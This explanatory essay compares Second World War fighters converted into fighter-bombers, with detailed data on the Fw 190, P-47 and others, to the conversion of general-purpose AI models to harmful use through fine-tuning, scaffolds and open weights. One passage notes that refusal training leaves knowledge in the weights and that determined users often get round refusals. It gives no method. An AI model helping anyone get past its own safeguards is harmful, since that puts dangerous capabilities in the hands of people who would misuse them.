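# Fighters Converted to Bombers in the Second World War, and the Conversion of General-Purpose AI Models to Harmful Use

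## Fighters, bombers and general-purpose AI models

A fighter-bomber is a fighter aircraft that carries bombs or rockets to attack targets on the ground or at sea. Fighter-bombers became common in the Second World War, when air forces armed fighters such as the German Focke-Wulf Fw 190 and the American Republic P-47 for work that bombers had previously done. Their experience is relevant to the engineering question of when people can cheaply adapt a design to another purpose and when they must build a new one.

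The same question now arises with general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which are trained on broad data and can do many different tasks. A developer trains such a model for ordinary work, but someone else may want to use it for fraud or for breaking into computers. Conversion means changing an existing aircraft or AI model, or how people use it, so that it does a job its designers did not intend. The alternative is a purpose-built design, made from the start for one kind of task.

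According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a new aircraft rarely went from conception to battle in less than three years and often took five or more. The US Army Air Forces (AAF) fought the whole war with types already in production or development before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The B-29, the largest bomber used in the war, took almost three years to go from the first experimental contract to the first delivery, and one B-29 airframe required as much material by weight as eleven P-51 fighters. An air force that discovered a new need in 1942 could adapt an aircraft it already had or wait for a new one until the war was nearly over.

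### What each type of aircraft was for

Fighters were designed to destroy other aircraft. Speed, climb and agility came first, because a pilot who got above his opponent could choose when to attack. Most fighters carried only a pilot, who also navigated and aimed the fixed guns by pointing the whole aircraft.

A bomber had to carry a heavy load a long way and hit a target. Light bombers carried up to about a ton, mostly against targets near the front. Medium bombers, in the American classification, flew at 8,000 to 14,000 feet against depots, fortified positions and railway yards. Heavy bombers had four engines and attacked distant targets, such as factories, from greater heights. Attack aircraft flew low in immediate support of troops. The US Army adopted the term "attack aircraft" in 1922, though people often called these aircraft light bombers. Because they flew close to the ground, their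 designers also wanted speed and manoeuvrability. The requirements for attack aircraft therefore overlapped with those for fighters well before P-47s carried bombs.

Larger bombers needed more men to fly long distances and bomb accurately, including gunners, a radio operator, a navigator and a bomb aimer. The aimer looked down through a bombsight, which used height, speed and wind to calculate when to release the bombs. The bomber's design had to give him a good view. In February 1945 Brigadier General Patrick Timberlake called the new B-32 unacceptable as a bomber and named the aimer's poor view during the bomb run as one of its two outstanding faults.

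Figures from The Army Air Forces in World War II show how far apart these demands pulled the designs.

| Aircraft | Type | Crew | Engines | Bombs (lb) | Combat range (miles) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-38 | Fighter, flown as a fighter-bomber | 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 600–700 |
| A-20 | Attack aircraft | 3 | 2 | 2,000 | about 650 |
| B-26 (1945) | Medium bomber | 6 | 2 | 4,000 | 1,100 |
| B-17G | Heavy bomber | 10 | 4 | 4,000 | more than 2,000 |

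Combat range is the total distance an aircraft could fly with its bombs. Planners expected it to reach targets only about two-fifths of that distance away, because it also needed fuel to form up, fight, return and keep a reserve. The A-20's figure is calculated from its normal radius of 250 miles using that rule. The P-38 carried the same load about as far as the A-20, with a crew of one instead of three. Both had a much shorter range than the B-17.

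### Engine power to spare

A fighter could lift that much because it had surplus horsepower. In *Design and Operation of United States Combat Aircraft* (1942), the Office of War Information told the American public that there was "no all-purpose plane", because a designer has only so much horsepower to allocate. It compared him to a man with $75 to spend on clothes, who has to make do with a cheap suit if he buys a $60 overcoat. Some of the horsepower keeps the aircraft in the air, and the designer can use the surplus for climb or to carry more fuel, armour, guns or bombs.

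The trade is easy to put in numbers, because the rate of climb depends directly on the surplus:

rate of climb = (power the propeller delivers − power needed for level flight) ÷ weight

One horsepower raises 33,000 pounds by one foot in a minute. A hypothetical fighter weighing 12,000 pounds, with 1,000 horsepower to spare, therefore climbs at 2,750 feet a minute, or about 2,350 with 2,000 pounds of bombs. A smaller fighter weighing 8,000 pounds, with 400 horsepower to spare, climbs at 1,650 feet a minute, or 1,320 with the same bombs. Both loaded figures are too high, because bombs add drag and the extra weight takes extra power to hold up. The error is larger for the smaller aircraft, since the bombs increase its weight by a quarter.

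Between 1939 and 1943 the power of fighter engines roughly doubled, because new fighters were given larger engines. The P-36, a standard American fighter of the late 1930s, used the Pratt & Whitney R-1830, which began at 950 horsepower. The P-47, which entered combat in April 1943, used the same company's R-2800, which produced more than 2,000. No single engine in the AAF's list of take-off ratings doubled in power, even by 1945. The Wright R-1820 came closest, going from 750 to 1,350 horsepower. Designers wanted the extra power for speed and height, but a pilot attacking a bridge or a supply column could use it to carry bombs and regain most of the aircraft's performance after dropping them.

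Bomber designers found it harder to make progress. The A-20's maximum bomb load rose from 2,400 to 4,000 pounds during the war, but its top speed and radius hardly changed, because its maximum weight grew from about 21,000 to 30,000 pounds without a matching rise in power.

Air forces could also use some fighters against ground targets without weakening themselves much at high altitude, because those aircraft performed poorly there. The Allison engine in the P-39 and P-40 lost power above about 12,000 feet, which left both aircraft outclassed in the high-altitude fighting over western Europe. This weakness mattered little near the ground, and the Office of War Information rated the P-40 as probably the most efficient fighter in the North African desert.

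### The Blenheim and the Corsair

The Bristol Blenheim, a British light bomber, shows what the older engines allowed. It was itself a conversion. Bristol built the original as a fast civil aircraft for the newspaper owner Lord Rothermere, and in 1935 it outran the fighters then in Royal Air Force (RAF) service. To make a bomber of it, the company raised the wing to clear space for a bomb bay and added a bomb aimer's position and a gun turret. The later Mark IV had two engines of 920 horsepower each, a crew of three and about 1,200 pounds of bombs. (The figure in Classic Warbirds' *Bristol Blenheim* is 1,320 pounds, made up of 1,000 in the bomb bay and 320 under the wings.)

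By 1940 the Blenheim's speed no longer protected it as intended. That May, the RAF sent Blenheims and single-engined Fairey Battles on daylight attacks against the German bridgeheads in France and the Low Countries. According to the RAF Museum's *Bristol Blenheim IV*, the RAF has never suffered heavier losses in operations of similar size.

Vought, an American company, proposed the Corsair to the US Navy in 1938 as a carrier fighter. Rex Beisel designed the smallest airframe that would take the new R-2800 engine, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *FG-1D Corsair*. The Corsair later carried bombs on racks under its inner wings. Early models could carry two 1,000-pound bombs and late ones 4,000 pounds of bombs, while the aircraft itself weighed about 9,000 pounds empty. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *F4U-4 Corsair* lists one pilot and one 2,000-horsepower engine.

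The two aircraft had nearly the same total power, with 1,840 horsepower for the Blenheim and 2,000 for the early Corsair. The Blenheim carried about two-thirds of a pound of bombs per horsepower, and the early Corsair carried a full pound. The gap was far wider per crew member, at 400 pounds for the Blenheim and 2,000 for the early Corsair. The late Corsair carried twice as much as the early one, partly because it had more power. The National WWII Museum lists the F4U-4 version at up to 2,450 horsepower, but the load grew by a much larger proportion than the power.

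The comparison makes the fighter look better than it should, because the Blenheim had a longer range and was an older design. Classic Warbirds gives the Blenheim IV a range of 1,950 miles, while the National WWII Museum gives the F4U-4 only 900. Aircraft seldom reach their maximum range with a full bomb load, but the gap is still large enough to matter. The civil aircraft from which the Blenheim was developed also flew five years before the Corsair. Bombers eventually used the R-2800 as well. The Douglas A-26 of 1944 had two of them and carried three men and 4,000 pounds of bombs over a combat range of 1,000 miles. That is 2,000 pounds per engine, the same as the early Corsair. The converted fighter therefore carried a similar load per engine to a purpose-built bomber of its own generation, and the navy was buying it anyway.

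### Making and changing an AI model

Before general-purpose models, AI developers mostly built a separate system for each job. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), the developer picks a task, such as scoring applicants for credit, gathers past cases with known answers and trains a system to reproduce those answers. A new task usually means building another system from scratch. Developers can adapt an old one with a little new data, but for this sort of prediction they generally find it simpler to rebuild.

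The developer first trains a general-purpose model on a broader task, which is to predict words hidden in an enormous body of text. After each attempt, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, to make the right word more probable. A large model has billions of weights. By the end of training, they hold an internal representation of language that, as Wang and colleagues explain, is useful for many tasks the model was not specifically trained to do. This breadth is roughly analogous to a fighter's surplus horsepower.

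Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. It uses much the same arithmetic as the original training but starts from weights that already work. Wang and colleagues point out that someone can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and without the developer knowing what the fine-tuning is for.

Other changes do not alter the weights. A user can write different instructions. A programmer can build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps. Inside a scaffold, a model that produces only text can call a program, receive the result and go on to the next step. Fine-tuning is like rebuilding part of the aircraft, while adding a scaffold is more like fitting external equipment and changing the flight plan.

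An outsider's options depend on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it. A hosted model stays on the computers of its developer or another provider, and customers use it over the internet. Customers can write instructions and build scaffolds, and some providers also sell fine-tuning, but the provider can watch for abuse and close accounts.

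Developers also try to prevent certain uses of their models. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but generally leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, which is one reason determined users have often got round the refusals. Data filtering happens earlier, when the developer removes hazardous material from the training text so that the model does not learn it.

### Cost, reversibility and the limits of the design

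The important points of comparison between the aircraft and the models are how much a conversion costs, whether anyone can undo it, and how far the original design limits the new use.

Converting a fighter takes parts and workshop hours, adds weight that reduces its performance, and keeps it out of air combat while it is bombing. Converting a model takes computing time, data and skilled labour, and may damage the model's other abilities. In both cases, how much this matters depends largely on what it would take to start from scratch. Someone who converts an open-weight model avoids the largest expense, the original training, which the developer has already paid for.

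A pilot who releases his bombs regains most of his fighter's performance within seconds, and someone who has fine-tuned a model can return to the original by loading the old weights. A developer who wants to stop the misuse of an open-weight model has a harder task, because nobody can recall the model from the people who have downloaded it.

Some conversions disappointed because of the limits of the original design. In 1943 the AAF tried a modified B-17 bomber, the YB-40, as a long-range escort for other bombers, without success. The RAF made night fighters out of Blenheims, with modest results that the RAF Museum attributes to their lack of speed. After the German Stuka dive bomber's early successes, AAF leaders considered redesigning the A-20 as a dive bomber but found the technical difficulties too great. They then fitted the P-51 fighter with dive brakes and bomb racks and called it the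 A-36. It performed well enough, but according to The Army Air Forces in World War II an ordinary fighter with racks proved much more useful. Conversions went badly when the new job required a quality that the designers had traded away, rather than one the design had in excess. Similarly, a model may lack knowledge that its developer filtered out, and fine-tuning cannot give it the physical ability to do laboratory work.

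The cases differ most in who does the converting. A fighter was already a weapon, and the air force that fitted it with bombs owned it and usually had the manufacturer's willing help. A person who misuses an AI model is usually working against the developer's rules, and often against refusal training as well, so part of the effort goes into defeating obstacles that aircraft makers had no reason to build. However, anyone who has fine-tuned an open-weight model can copy the result as easily as any other file, whereas a ground crew that had fitted bomb racks to one fighter had to do the whole job again on the next.

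## Racks, guns, fuel and armour: changes to the aircraft and their cost

The conversion of the Fw 190 began with a single rack under the fuselage, the ETC 501. It could hold one 250 or 500 kg bomb (551 or 1,102 lb), four 50 kg bombs with an adapter, or a drop tank (an external fuel tank that the pilot can release in flight). According to History of War's *Focke-Wulf Fw 190A*, the first version able to carry the rack was the A-3, which reached its first fighter unit in March 1942.

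The German Air Ministry hoped that the Focke-Wulf Fw 190 fighter could replace the ageing Henschel 123 biplane and some of its Junkers Ju 87 Stuka dive bombers. Baugher's *Modeller's Guide to Focke-Wulf Fw 190 Variants, Part II* describes trials in May 1942 with one of the earliest Fw 190s, which had small racks under its wings and fuselage. The results were promising, but weight was a problem from the beginning, because an aircraft attacking troops had to carry both bombs and armour against ground fire.

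### Guns, kits and balance

The rack itself slowed the Fw 190 very little. Crump (2016), writing on a flight-simulator forum, gives 510 km/h for an aircraft with the rack and 517 km/h for a clean one, a difference of about 4 mph. Some of that difference came from the inner wheel doors, which only the clean aircraft had. A forum post is weak evidence, but the figure is plausible because History of War gives the same 4 mph loss for a later pair of racks under the wings.

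Bombs weighed far more than racks, so the designers of the Fw 190 fighter-bombers removed guns to save weight, usually the two MG FF cannon in the outer wings. These were an old design. Each had 55 rounds, enough for about six seconds of firing, and fired shells at 585 metres a second, against 840 for the cannon in the British Spitfire V. Some Fw 190s used purely as fighters also flew without them. The fighter-bombers kept two better cannon where the wings met the fuselage and, in most early versions, two machine guns above the engine. Baugher judges that removing the outer cannon kept the loss of performance small despite the extra weight.

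Focke-Wulf packaged changes like these as kits. A factory kit, marked U in the aircraft's designation, was normally fitted during production, though the company's technicians sometimes installed one in the field. A field kit, marked R, was simpler, and ordinary ground crews could fit or remove it. An Fw 190G-8/R5 was the G-8 version with field kit 5. Kits added bombs, cameras, rockets, heavier guns or extra radios, and one aircraft could have several. Once the company had designed a field kit, squadrons could repeat the change without further design or factory work.

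Heavy loads also upset an aircraft's balance. Focke-Wulf moved the A-5's engine six inches forward to balance heavy loads carried further back. The A-6 had a lighter but stronger wing, because accumulated equipment had made the aircraft heavier. On the A-8, the company moved the bomb rack 20 cm forward to balance a new tank behind the cockpit, and left off the inner wheel doors because they got in the way of some loads. By then the factory fitted the rack as standard, even on aircraft meant for air combat.

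The empty weight rose from 6,393 lb on the A-3 to 7,652 lb on the A-8, while take-off power stayed at 1,700 horsepower and top speed fell from 418 to 408 mph. Much of the added equipment, including heavier guns, was for shooting down aircraft, so bombing does not account for all of these changes.

Historians disagree about the Fw 190's maximum bomb load. For the A-5/U3, a fighter-bomber of 1943, most of the sources that History of War consulted give 1,000 kg. That would require a 250 kg bomb under each wing as well as 500 kg under the fuselage. But the aircraft appears to have had wing racks for only four 50 kg bombs, which brings the total to 700 kg. Another variant, the A-5/U13, had the larger wing racks and could carry 1,000 kg, so some of the disagreement may come from confusing the two.

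### Armour on the F series

The F series was designed to attack troops and vehicles at low level. Focke-Wulf added armour plates to protect the fuel tanks, engine and undercarriage from rifle and machine-gun fire from below. To limit the weight, its designers gave up plates they had planned for the cockpit walls. They also raised the pressure in the shock absorbers instead of fitting stronger undercarriage legs.

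The series grew out of a factory kit, the A-4/U3. Focke-Wulf built only 18 of these, but squadrons wanted more, and the company made the armoured version a separate production series. It renamed the existing aircraft F-1, and by May 1943 it had built 271 of the next version, the F-2. From the F-3 onwards, most aircraft had four small bomb racks under the wings as well as the large one under the fuselage. Later ones also had a radio for talking directly to army units on the ground.

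An F-series aircraft could fly only 500 to 600 km, or about 310 to 370 miles. Focke-Wulf left the extra armour plates off later examples of the F-8, the most numerous version, to save weight and improve the handling. The company also built three F-3s with a 30 mm cannon under each wing, but the guns made the aircraft too heavy, and their shells could not penetrate the armour of the Soviet T-34 tank.

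### Fuel on the G series

The G series was for more distant targets. In the autumn of 1942 Focke-Wulf began work on a version with a bomb under the fuselage and a 300-litre drop tank under each wing. The two tanks held 468 kg of fuel and brought the total to 880 kg, more than twice what the aircraft carried internally. To compensate, the designers removed the machine guns above the engine and the outer cannon. That left two guns, which Baugher says had a reduced supply of 150 rounds each. Some aircraft had an extra oil tank where the machine guns had been, because the engine now ran longer on each flight.

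History of War's *Focke-Wulf Fw 190G* gives the G-1 a maximum range of 932 miles, compared with 497 for the A-3 on its internal fuel. More than twice the fuel gave the G-1 not quite twice the range, as one would expect when some of the extra fuel is burned carrying the tanks.

How much speed the aircraft lost depended heavily on the racks that held those tanks. Focke-Wulf tried four kinds:

| Version | Racks under the wings | Speed lost to the racks | What they could hold |
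| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-1 | Ju 87 type, with large fairings | 25 mph | Fuel tanks |
| G-2 | Messerschmitt type, without fairings | 2 or 9 mph | Fuel tanks |
| G-3 | Focke-Wulf type, with fairings | 11 mph | Fuel tanks or bombs |
| G-8 | ETC 503 | 4 mph | Fuel tanks or bombs |

The first three figures are for aircraft that had already dropped their tanks. History of War also reports that the Ju 87 racks cut the G-1's top speed to 298 mph. That figure probably describes an aircraft still carrying its tanks, because Baugher puts the loss from the empty racks at only 40 km/h (25 mph). Baugher says the smooth fairings on these racks worked well with a tank attached but caused a lot of drag once it was dropped. The Messerschmitt racks caused less drag because most of the supporting structure fell away with the tank. Baugher puts the remaining loss at 15 km/h (9 mph), while History of War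 lists the G-2 as only 2 mph slower than the standard A-5/U8. Both sources rate the Messerschmitt racks well above the Ju 87 racks.

On the G-3, Focke-Wulf replaced a good rack with one of its own that slowed the aircraft more but could hold a 250 kg bomb instead of a fuel tank. A squadron could load one bomb and two tanks for a distant target, two bombs and one tank for a nearer one, or three bombs for a close one. For a bomber unit, that choice was probably worth losing 9 mph. The ETC 503 racks on the G-8 then offered the same choice for a loss of only 4 mph.

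With one 500 kg bomb and two drop tanks, the G-8 had a range of 1,052 miles. The G-8/R5 added four small bomb racks under the wings. Fully loaded, it weighed 11,463 lb, reached 279 mph and had a combat range of 699 miles. The A-8 fighter on which Focke-Wulf based it could reach 408 mph at 20,670 feet. Some of the 129 mph gap may be due to altitude, since History of War gives none for the slower figure, but a pilot who met enemy fighters before dropping his load was clearly in danger.

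Weight also determined which airfields the aircraft could use. A wing of fixed size has to move faster to lift more, and the speed needed for take-off rises with the square root of the weight. A heavier aircraft also accelerates more slowly, so for the same engine thrust:

length of take-off run ∝ weight²

The loaded G-8/R5 was 31 per cent heavier than an A-3 at its maximum weight, with the same type of engine and the same wing area. It therefore needed about 14 per cent more speed to take off and a run about 70 per cent longer. In emergencies the Germans adapted a few G-series aircraft to carry single bombs of 1,000, 1,600 or even 1,800 kg. These aircraft needed special racks, a strengthened undercarriage, stronger tyres and 1,200 to 1,300 metres of runway. An 1,800 kg bomb weighs about 4,000 lb, so a single-engined aircraft could take off with the combat load of a B-17. But this was no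 longer a minor change to an ordinary fighter, and the aircraft could no longer use small airfields near the front.

Production of the G series ended in early 1944, after about 800 aircraft by Baugher's count or 1,300 by History of War's. Late G-8s had fuselage machine guns again and were practically the same as F-8s. Focke-Wulf could make a long-range fighter-bomber by adding a kit to the F-8, so it no longer needed a separate series.

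### The P-47: racks that came from the search for range

Republic first planned the P-47 as a light interceptor, but the prototype that flew in 1941 weighed more than twice as much as the original concept, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force. Its turbo-supercharger, a compressor driven by exhaust gas, kept the engine supplied with air at high altitude. Smithsonian Magazine gives the P-47's speed as 433 mph at 30,000 feet. Early P-47s climbed poorly and lacked the range to stay with the bombers they escorted.

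Most of the P-47's bombing equipment came from efforts to extend its range. The P-47C, the first version fit for combat, had shackles under the belly that could hold either a fuel tank or a bomb. Combat units still wanted more range, so Republic produced the P-47D-15, which had more internal fuel and connections for a drop tank under each wing (Goebel 2026, *P-47 In Service*). The pylons that held the tanks could also hold bombs. History of War's *Republic P-47D Thunderbolt* adds that the D-15 had stronger wings. Republic had to do much of this work for the escort role anyway, so equipping the aircraft for bombing took little extra work.

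The D-15 could carry up to 2,500 lb with all three positions in use. The 368th Fighter Group, which flew the type, lists the usual choices in *The Republic P-47 Thunderbolt "The Big Beautiful Jug"* as two 1,000 lb bombs or three 500 lb bombs. The maximum presumably combines two 1,000 lb bombs under the wings with one 500 lb bomb under the belly. Air Force Marathon (2025) gives only 1,500 lb, which matches the load of three 500 lb bombs. Some P-47s also carried 4.5-inch rockets in clusters of three tubes, but these were inaccurate. Late P-47Ds had mounts for ten 5-inch rockets, which were much better.

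The wing pylons slowed the aircraft far more than the ETC 501 slowed the Fw 190. In a post on a flight-simulator forum, bies (2018) gives the loss as 45 mph for the first design and about 15 mph for a more streamlined one. The effect on drag was larger than those figures suggest. At top speed the engine's power all goes into overcoming drag. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, and power is drag multiplied by speed, so:

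power ∝ (drag of the aircraft's shape) × speed³

If a clean P-47 reached 433 mph and one with the first pylons reached 388 on the same power, the pylons had increased its drag at a given speed by a factor of (433 ÷ 388)³, or about 1.39. The better pylons added only about 11 per cent. The extra drag also reduced range, because the aircraft burned more fuel over the same distance. The pylons stayed on after the pilot dropped his bombs and tanks, so they added drag for the whole flight.

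Squadrons could also add wing racks to older P-47s, but bies notes that this took maintenance crews many man-hours. The Fw 190 kits were designed for crews to install, but the P-47's wings needed fuel pipes as well as racks, and these were much easier to install in the factory.

Several features that Republic had chosen for air combat turned out to suit the P-47 to ground attack. Its engine was air-cooled, so it had no radiator or coolant pipes for a bullet to puncture, and the structure around it was strong. The aircraft also had armour for the pilot and eight heavy machine guns. The larger propeller that Republic introduced to improve the rate of climb also shortened the take-off run, which had been unpleasantly long. Goebel adds that pilots returning from escort missions began shooting at targets on the ground, which showed people how good a fighter-bomber the aircraft could be.

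The P-47's turbo-supercharger was of little use near the ground, but its engine was still powerful enough to carry a heavy load. The aircraft's maximum weight rose from 13,360 lb on the first production version to 19,400 lb on later models with full tanks and two 1,000 lb bombs. No other single-engined fighter of the war weighed as much, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

The Soviet Union received 203 P-47s and was unimpressed. It already had the Il-2, a purpose-built attack aircraft, and Goebel reports that the P-47 could not compete with the heavily armoured Il-2 in close support of troops. The P-47 was tough for a fighter, but Republic had not designed it primarily to withstand ground fire.

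### Bomb load per dollar and per crew member

*Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' Statistical Digest, lists the average estimated price of each type of aircraft, including the guns and radios installed at the factory. In fiscal year 1944, which ran from July 1943 to June 1944, a P-47 cost $85,578 and a B-17 cost $204,370. These prices can be compared with the P-47's maximum load and the normal combat loads of four bombers.

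| Aircraft | Price | Bombs (lb) | Bombs per $1,000 (lb) | Crew | Bombs per crew member (lb) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-47 | $85,578 | 2,500 | 29 | 1 | 2,500 |
| A-20 | $100,800 | 2,000 | 20 | 3 | 667 |
| A-26 | $192,457 | 4,000 | 21 | 3 | 1,333 |
| B-26 | $192,427 | 4,000 | 21 | 6 | 667 |
| B-17 | $204,370 | 4,000 | 20 | 10 | 400 |

The four bombers carried almost the same bomb load per dollar, even though one of them cost twice as much as another. The P-47 carried about 40 to 50 per cent more per dollar, but that advantage depends on the load. With two 1,000 lb bombs it carried 23 lb per $1,000, only slightly more than the bombers, and with three 500 lb bombs it carried 18 lb, which is less. The bombers' figures also depend on the load. With its maximum of 4,000 lb, the A-20 carried 40 lb per $1,000, well above the P-47.

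The P-47's smaller crew was a clearer advantage. Even with 1,500 lb of bombs, a P-47 carried more per man than any of the bombers. A B-17 needed ten men to deliver 4,000 lb, while two men in fully loaded P-47s could deliver 5,000 lb. The prices in the Digest leave out training, so they understate the advantage of the smaller crew. They also leave out spare parts and anything added at the modification centres, which altered new aircraft after they left the factory. If a centre installed the racks, the price would not include them.

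A bomber crew did things that a fighter pilot could not. Bomb load per crew member counts every pound as equally useful, whether or not the bombs hit anything.

### How range changes the answer

These figures apply only to targets that every aircraft could reach. Planners took an aircraft's reach to be two-fifths of its combat range, which gave the A-20 a reach of about 250 miles, the A-26 400, the B-26 440 and the B-17 more than 800. If a P-47 with a full bomb load flew about as far as a P-38 with 2,000 lb, its combat range was 600 to 700 miles and its reach 240 to 280.

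The comparison above holds for a target 200 miles away. To reach one 300 miles away, the P-47 needed more fuel, and the obvious place to carry it was under the wings, in place of the large bombs. According to the 368th Fighter Group, two 108-gallon tanks added 150 miles of range, which would extend the reach to between 300 and 340 miles. The belly rack could still hold a 500 lb bomb, but the load fell by four-fifths, to 6 lb per $1,000, while the B-26 still carried 21 lb per $1,000.

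Later P-47s could fly much further, up to 1,800 miles with tanks in all three positions, but that left nowhere to put a bomb. The B-17's 20 lb per $1,000 looked mediocre close to the front, but it was the only aircraft in the table that could deliver any bombs at 600 miles, which made it the best option against distant factories.

The Fw 190G had the same problem. It could fly more than 1,000 miles only with one bomb and two fuel tanks, and with three bombs it could only attack targets much closer to home. Racks let squadrons choose between fuel and bombs, but the engine and wing still limited the total load.

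### Money already spent

The table counts the P-47's full price as a cost of bombing, which is too high if an air force already owns the aircraft for another reason. Bombing then adds only the cost of the racks and the labour to fit them, and the loss of the flying that the aircraft would otherwise do as a fighter.

The Digest does not list the price of a rack. If, for illustration, the racks and fittings cost 2 per cent of the price of a P-47, or about $1,700, then adding them to a fighter already in service would let it carry 2,500 lb of bombs. That is about 1,460 lb per $1,000, fifty times the figure in the table. The exact percentage matters less than the large difference in price between the rack and the aircraft.

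Prices over the whole war support this. The average P-47 cost $105,594 in fiscal 1942, before it had wing racks. By fiscal 1945 it had wing pylons, rocket mounts, a better canopy and a more powerful engine, yet it cost $83,001, about a fifth less. The added equipment must have cost something, but building thousands of aircraft saved much more.

Whether to count the price of the aircraft depends on why the air force bought it. P-51s gradually took over most of the escort work in Europe because they could fly further, which freed P-47s for other tasks. The AAF had already paid for those P-47s, so their price can be left out. But it also accepted 7,065 new P-47s in 1944, when the type was becoming the main aircraft in its fighter-bomber force. If it ordered an aircraft mainly to drop bombs, the full price was a cost of bombing, and 29 lb per $1,000 is the fairer figure. The P-47 also cost more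 than the P-51, which was priced at $51,572 that year.

Even a newly ordered P-47 benefited from money spent earlier, because Republic had finished the design and had two factories producing it. Production of the purpose-built A-26 bomber was just starting. In 1943 the AAF accepted nine A-26s and 4,428 P-47s. The average price of an A-26 fell from $254,624 in fiscal 1943 to $175,892 by fiscal 1945, as production grew. For a buyer in 1943, the A-26's scarcity was a bigger obstacle than its high price.

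The Germans had the same advantage with the Fw 190. Arado, one of several companies that built the fighter versions, produced the F-3 at its Warnemünde factory. Workshops also rebuilt damaged fighters as ground-attack aircraft. When restorers in Washington examined a surviving F-8, they found an older identification plate on the fuselage. The aircraft had begun as an A-7 fighter, and a German workshop had repaired it, converted it and sent it back to the front under a new serial number.

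## Tactics and results in combat

A rack let a fighter carry bombs but did not help the pilot aim them. He had no bombsight or bomb aimer, only a gunsight that showed where his bullets would go, and he had to judge how far below their path a bomb would fall. Releasing the bomb closer to the target reduced his error but brought him within range of light anti-aircraft guns. Air forces tried several ways to solve this problem between 1940 and 1944, with very uneven results.

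### High-level raids on London, 1940

The Luftwaffe, the German air force, began using fighter-bombers over England after its Stuka dive bombers had failed there. According to Goss, in *What was the Impact of the Luftwaffe's 'Tip & Run' Bombing Attacks*, it lost 25 Stukas in two days in August 1940 and withdrew the type from front-line operations. An experimental unit had meanwhile been testing fighters with bombs. Its twin-engined Messerschmitt Bf 110s proved slow and vulnerable even after dropping their bombs, but the single-engined Bf 109 could defend itself, so the Luftwaffe chose it and began to retrain a third of its fighter groups.

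The pilots received only rudimentary training and used their gunsights as bombsights. From the beginning of October they bombed from medium and high altitude, usually with one 250 kg bomb each. According to the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Five*, Fighter Command, which ran Britain's fighter defences, found it difficult to intercept aircraft that crossed the coast so high. In October the Germans flew 2,633 fighter-bomber sorties (operational flights by single aircraft) against London and lost 29 aircraft, about 1.1 per cent of sorties.

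At one bomb per sortie, that makes about 660 tonnes of bombs in the month. But Goss describes the accuracy as generally poor, and the pilots thought the raids a waste. Adolf Galland, who commanded a fighter group in the battle, wrote that they had asked for drop tanks to extend their range but received bomb-release gear instead. They disliked bombing an enormous target from a great height without being able to see the effect. He thought the raids had nuisance value but very little military value. When the pilots protested, Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, answered that the fighters had already failed to protect the bombers and might as well disband if they could not bomb either.

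Galland complained mainly that a third of the fighters were no longer available for air combat, a reduction that the loss rate does not measure. When the RAF began sending fighters over France in January 1941, the Luftwaffe had to commit more of its own against them and had few to spare for bombing England.

### Low-level raids on the coast, 1942–43

One German fighter unit continued small-scale attacks on ships in the Channel. Frank Liesendahl, one of its squadron commanders, worked out a better method. His pilots approached at 450 km/h, five metres above the sea. About 1,800 metres from the target, they climbed to no more than 500 metres, levelled off and went into a shallow dive at 550 km/h, then pulled up and lobbed the bomb. Flying so low hid them from most radar, and the short range made up for the lack of a bombsight.

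The method took practice. Liesendahl's squadron trained for three months before the Luftwaffe authorised regular raids in March 1942. A second squadron joined that month without this training, and some of its pilots were men other squadrons had been glad to lose. British analysts counted 49 attacks in the first squadron's area in March and 17 in the second's, although the second squadron also faced stronger defences.

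Ships were good targets. German aircraft sank or damaged 32 per cent of the ships they attacked in daylight between July 1941 and February 1942, and 64 per cent between March and October 1942. These figures include all types of German aircraft, so the fighter-bombers were not responsible for all of this success, but they were clearly effective. Off Dieppe in August 1942, two fighter-bombers broke the back of the British destroyer HMS Berkeley.

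That summer both squadrons exchanged their Bf 109s for Fw 190s, which were faster and carried more than twice the bomb load. The squadrons increasingly attacked gasworks, railways and town centres. The British called these attacks "tip and run" raids, because the aircraft were often on their way home before the sirens sounded. Radar gave warning of only eight of the 44 attacks in August 1942.

The Luftwaffe also tried larger raids. On 31 October 1942 it sent its two squadrons, reinforced by ordinary fighter units, to Canterbury. Of the 48 bombs they aimed at the city, 31 hit it, according to *The Dwindling Threat*, a chapter of the British official history. On 20 January 1943, 28 fighter-bombers reached London at lunchtime, before the defenders could raise the barrage balloons whose cables kept low-flying aircraft away. One bomb hit a school and killed 38 children and six teachers.

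The same aircraft were almost useless at night. One night in April 1943, the Luftwaffe sent 30 of them to London. The pilots had no experience of night navigation and flew without navigators. The Germans believed that 27 had attacked the target, but only two bombs fell in the London defence region. Three pilots landed at an airfield in Kent, thinking they had reached France. The Luftwaffe lost six of the 30 aircraft.

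### Two verdicts on the German raids

The raids were militarily ineffective, judged by the damage they did. Each Fw 190 carried about half a ton of bombs, and in 1942 the fighter-bomber force seldom had more than 20 aircraft ready to fly. According to *The Dwindling Threat*, German aircraft of all types dropped about 6,500 tons on Britain that year, as much as in one month of the winter of 1940–41. Only a sixth of that tonnage fell by day.

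Goss reaches a more favourable verdict by taking into account how the British responded. Between March and November 1942 they increased the number of light anti-aircraft guns assigned to counter these raids from 43 to 543. They also set up about 150 extra observer posts and trained searchlight crews to use machine guns. By the end of September the RAF had committed five squadrons of Hawker Typhoons, its fastest new fighters. If each squadron had 18 aircraft, as Typhoon squadrons did in 1944, that was about 90 fighters against a German force of at most 28. One squadron flew 15 two-aircraft patrols a day. By the end of November it had shot down no aircraft and lost three Typhoons, one to anti-aircraft fire and two to the weather.

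The Germans lost 62 fighter-bombers and their pilots in 15 months. This was more than twice the number of aircraft the force had for most of the campaign, but Goss considers these losses sustainable. A comparable group of twin-engined bombers lost 122 aircraft and about 480 men over Britain in the same period.

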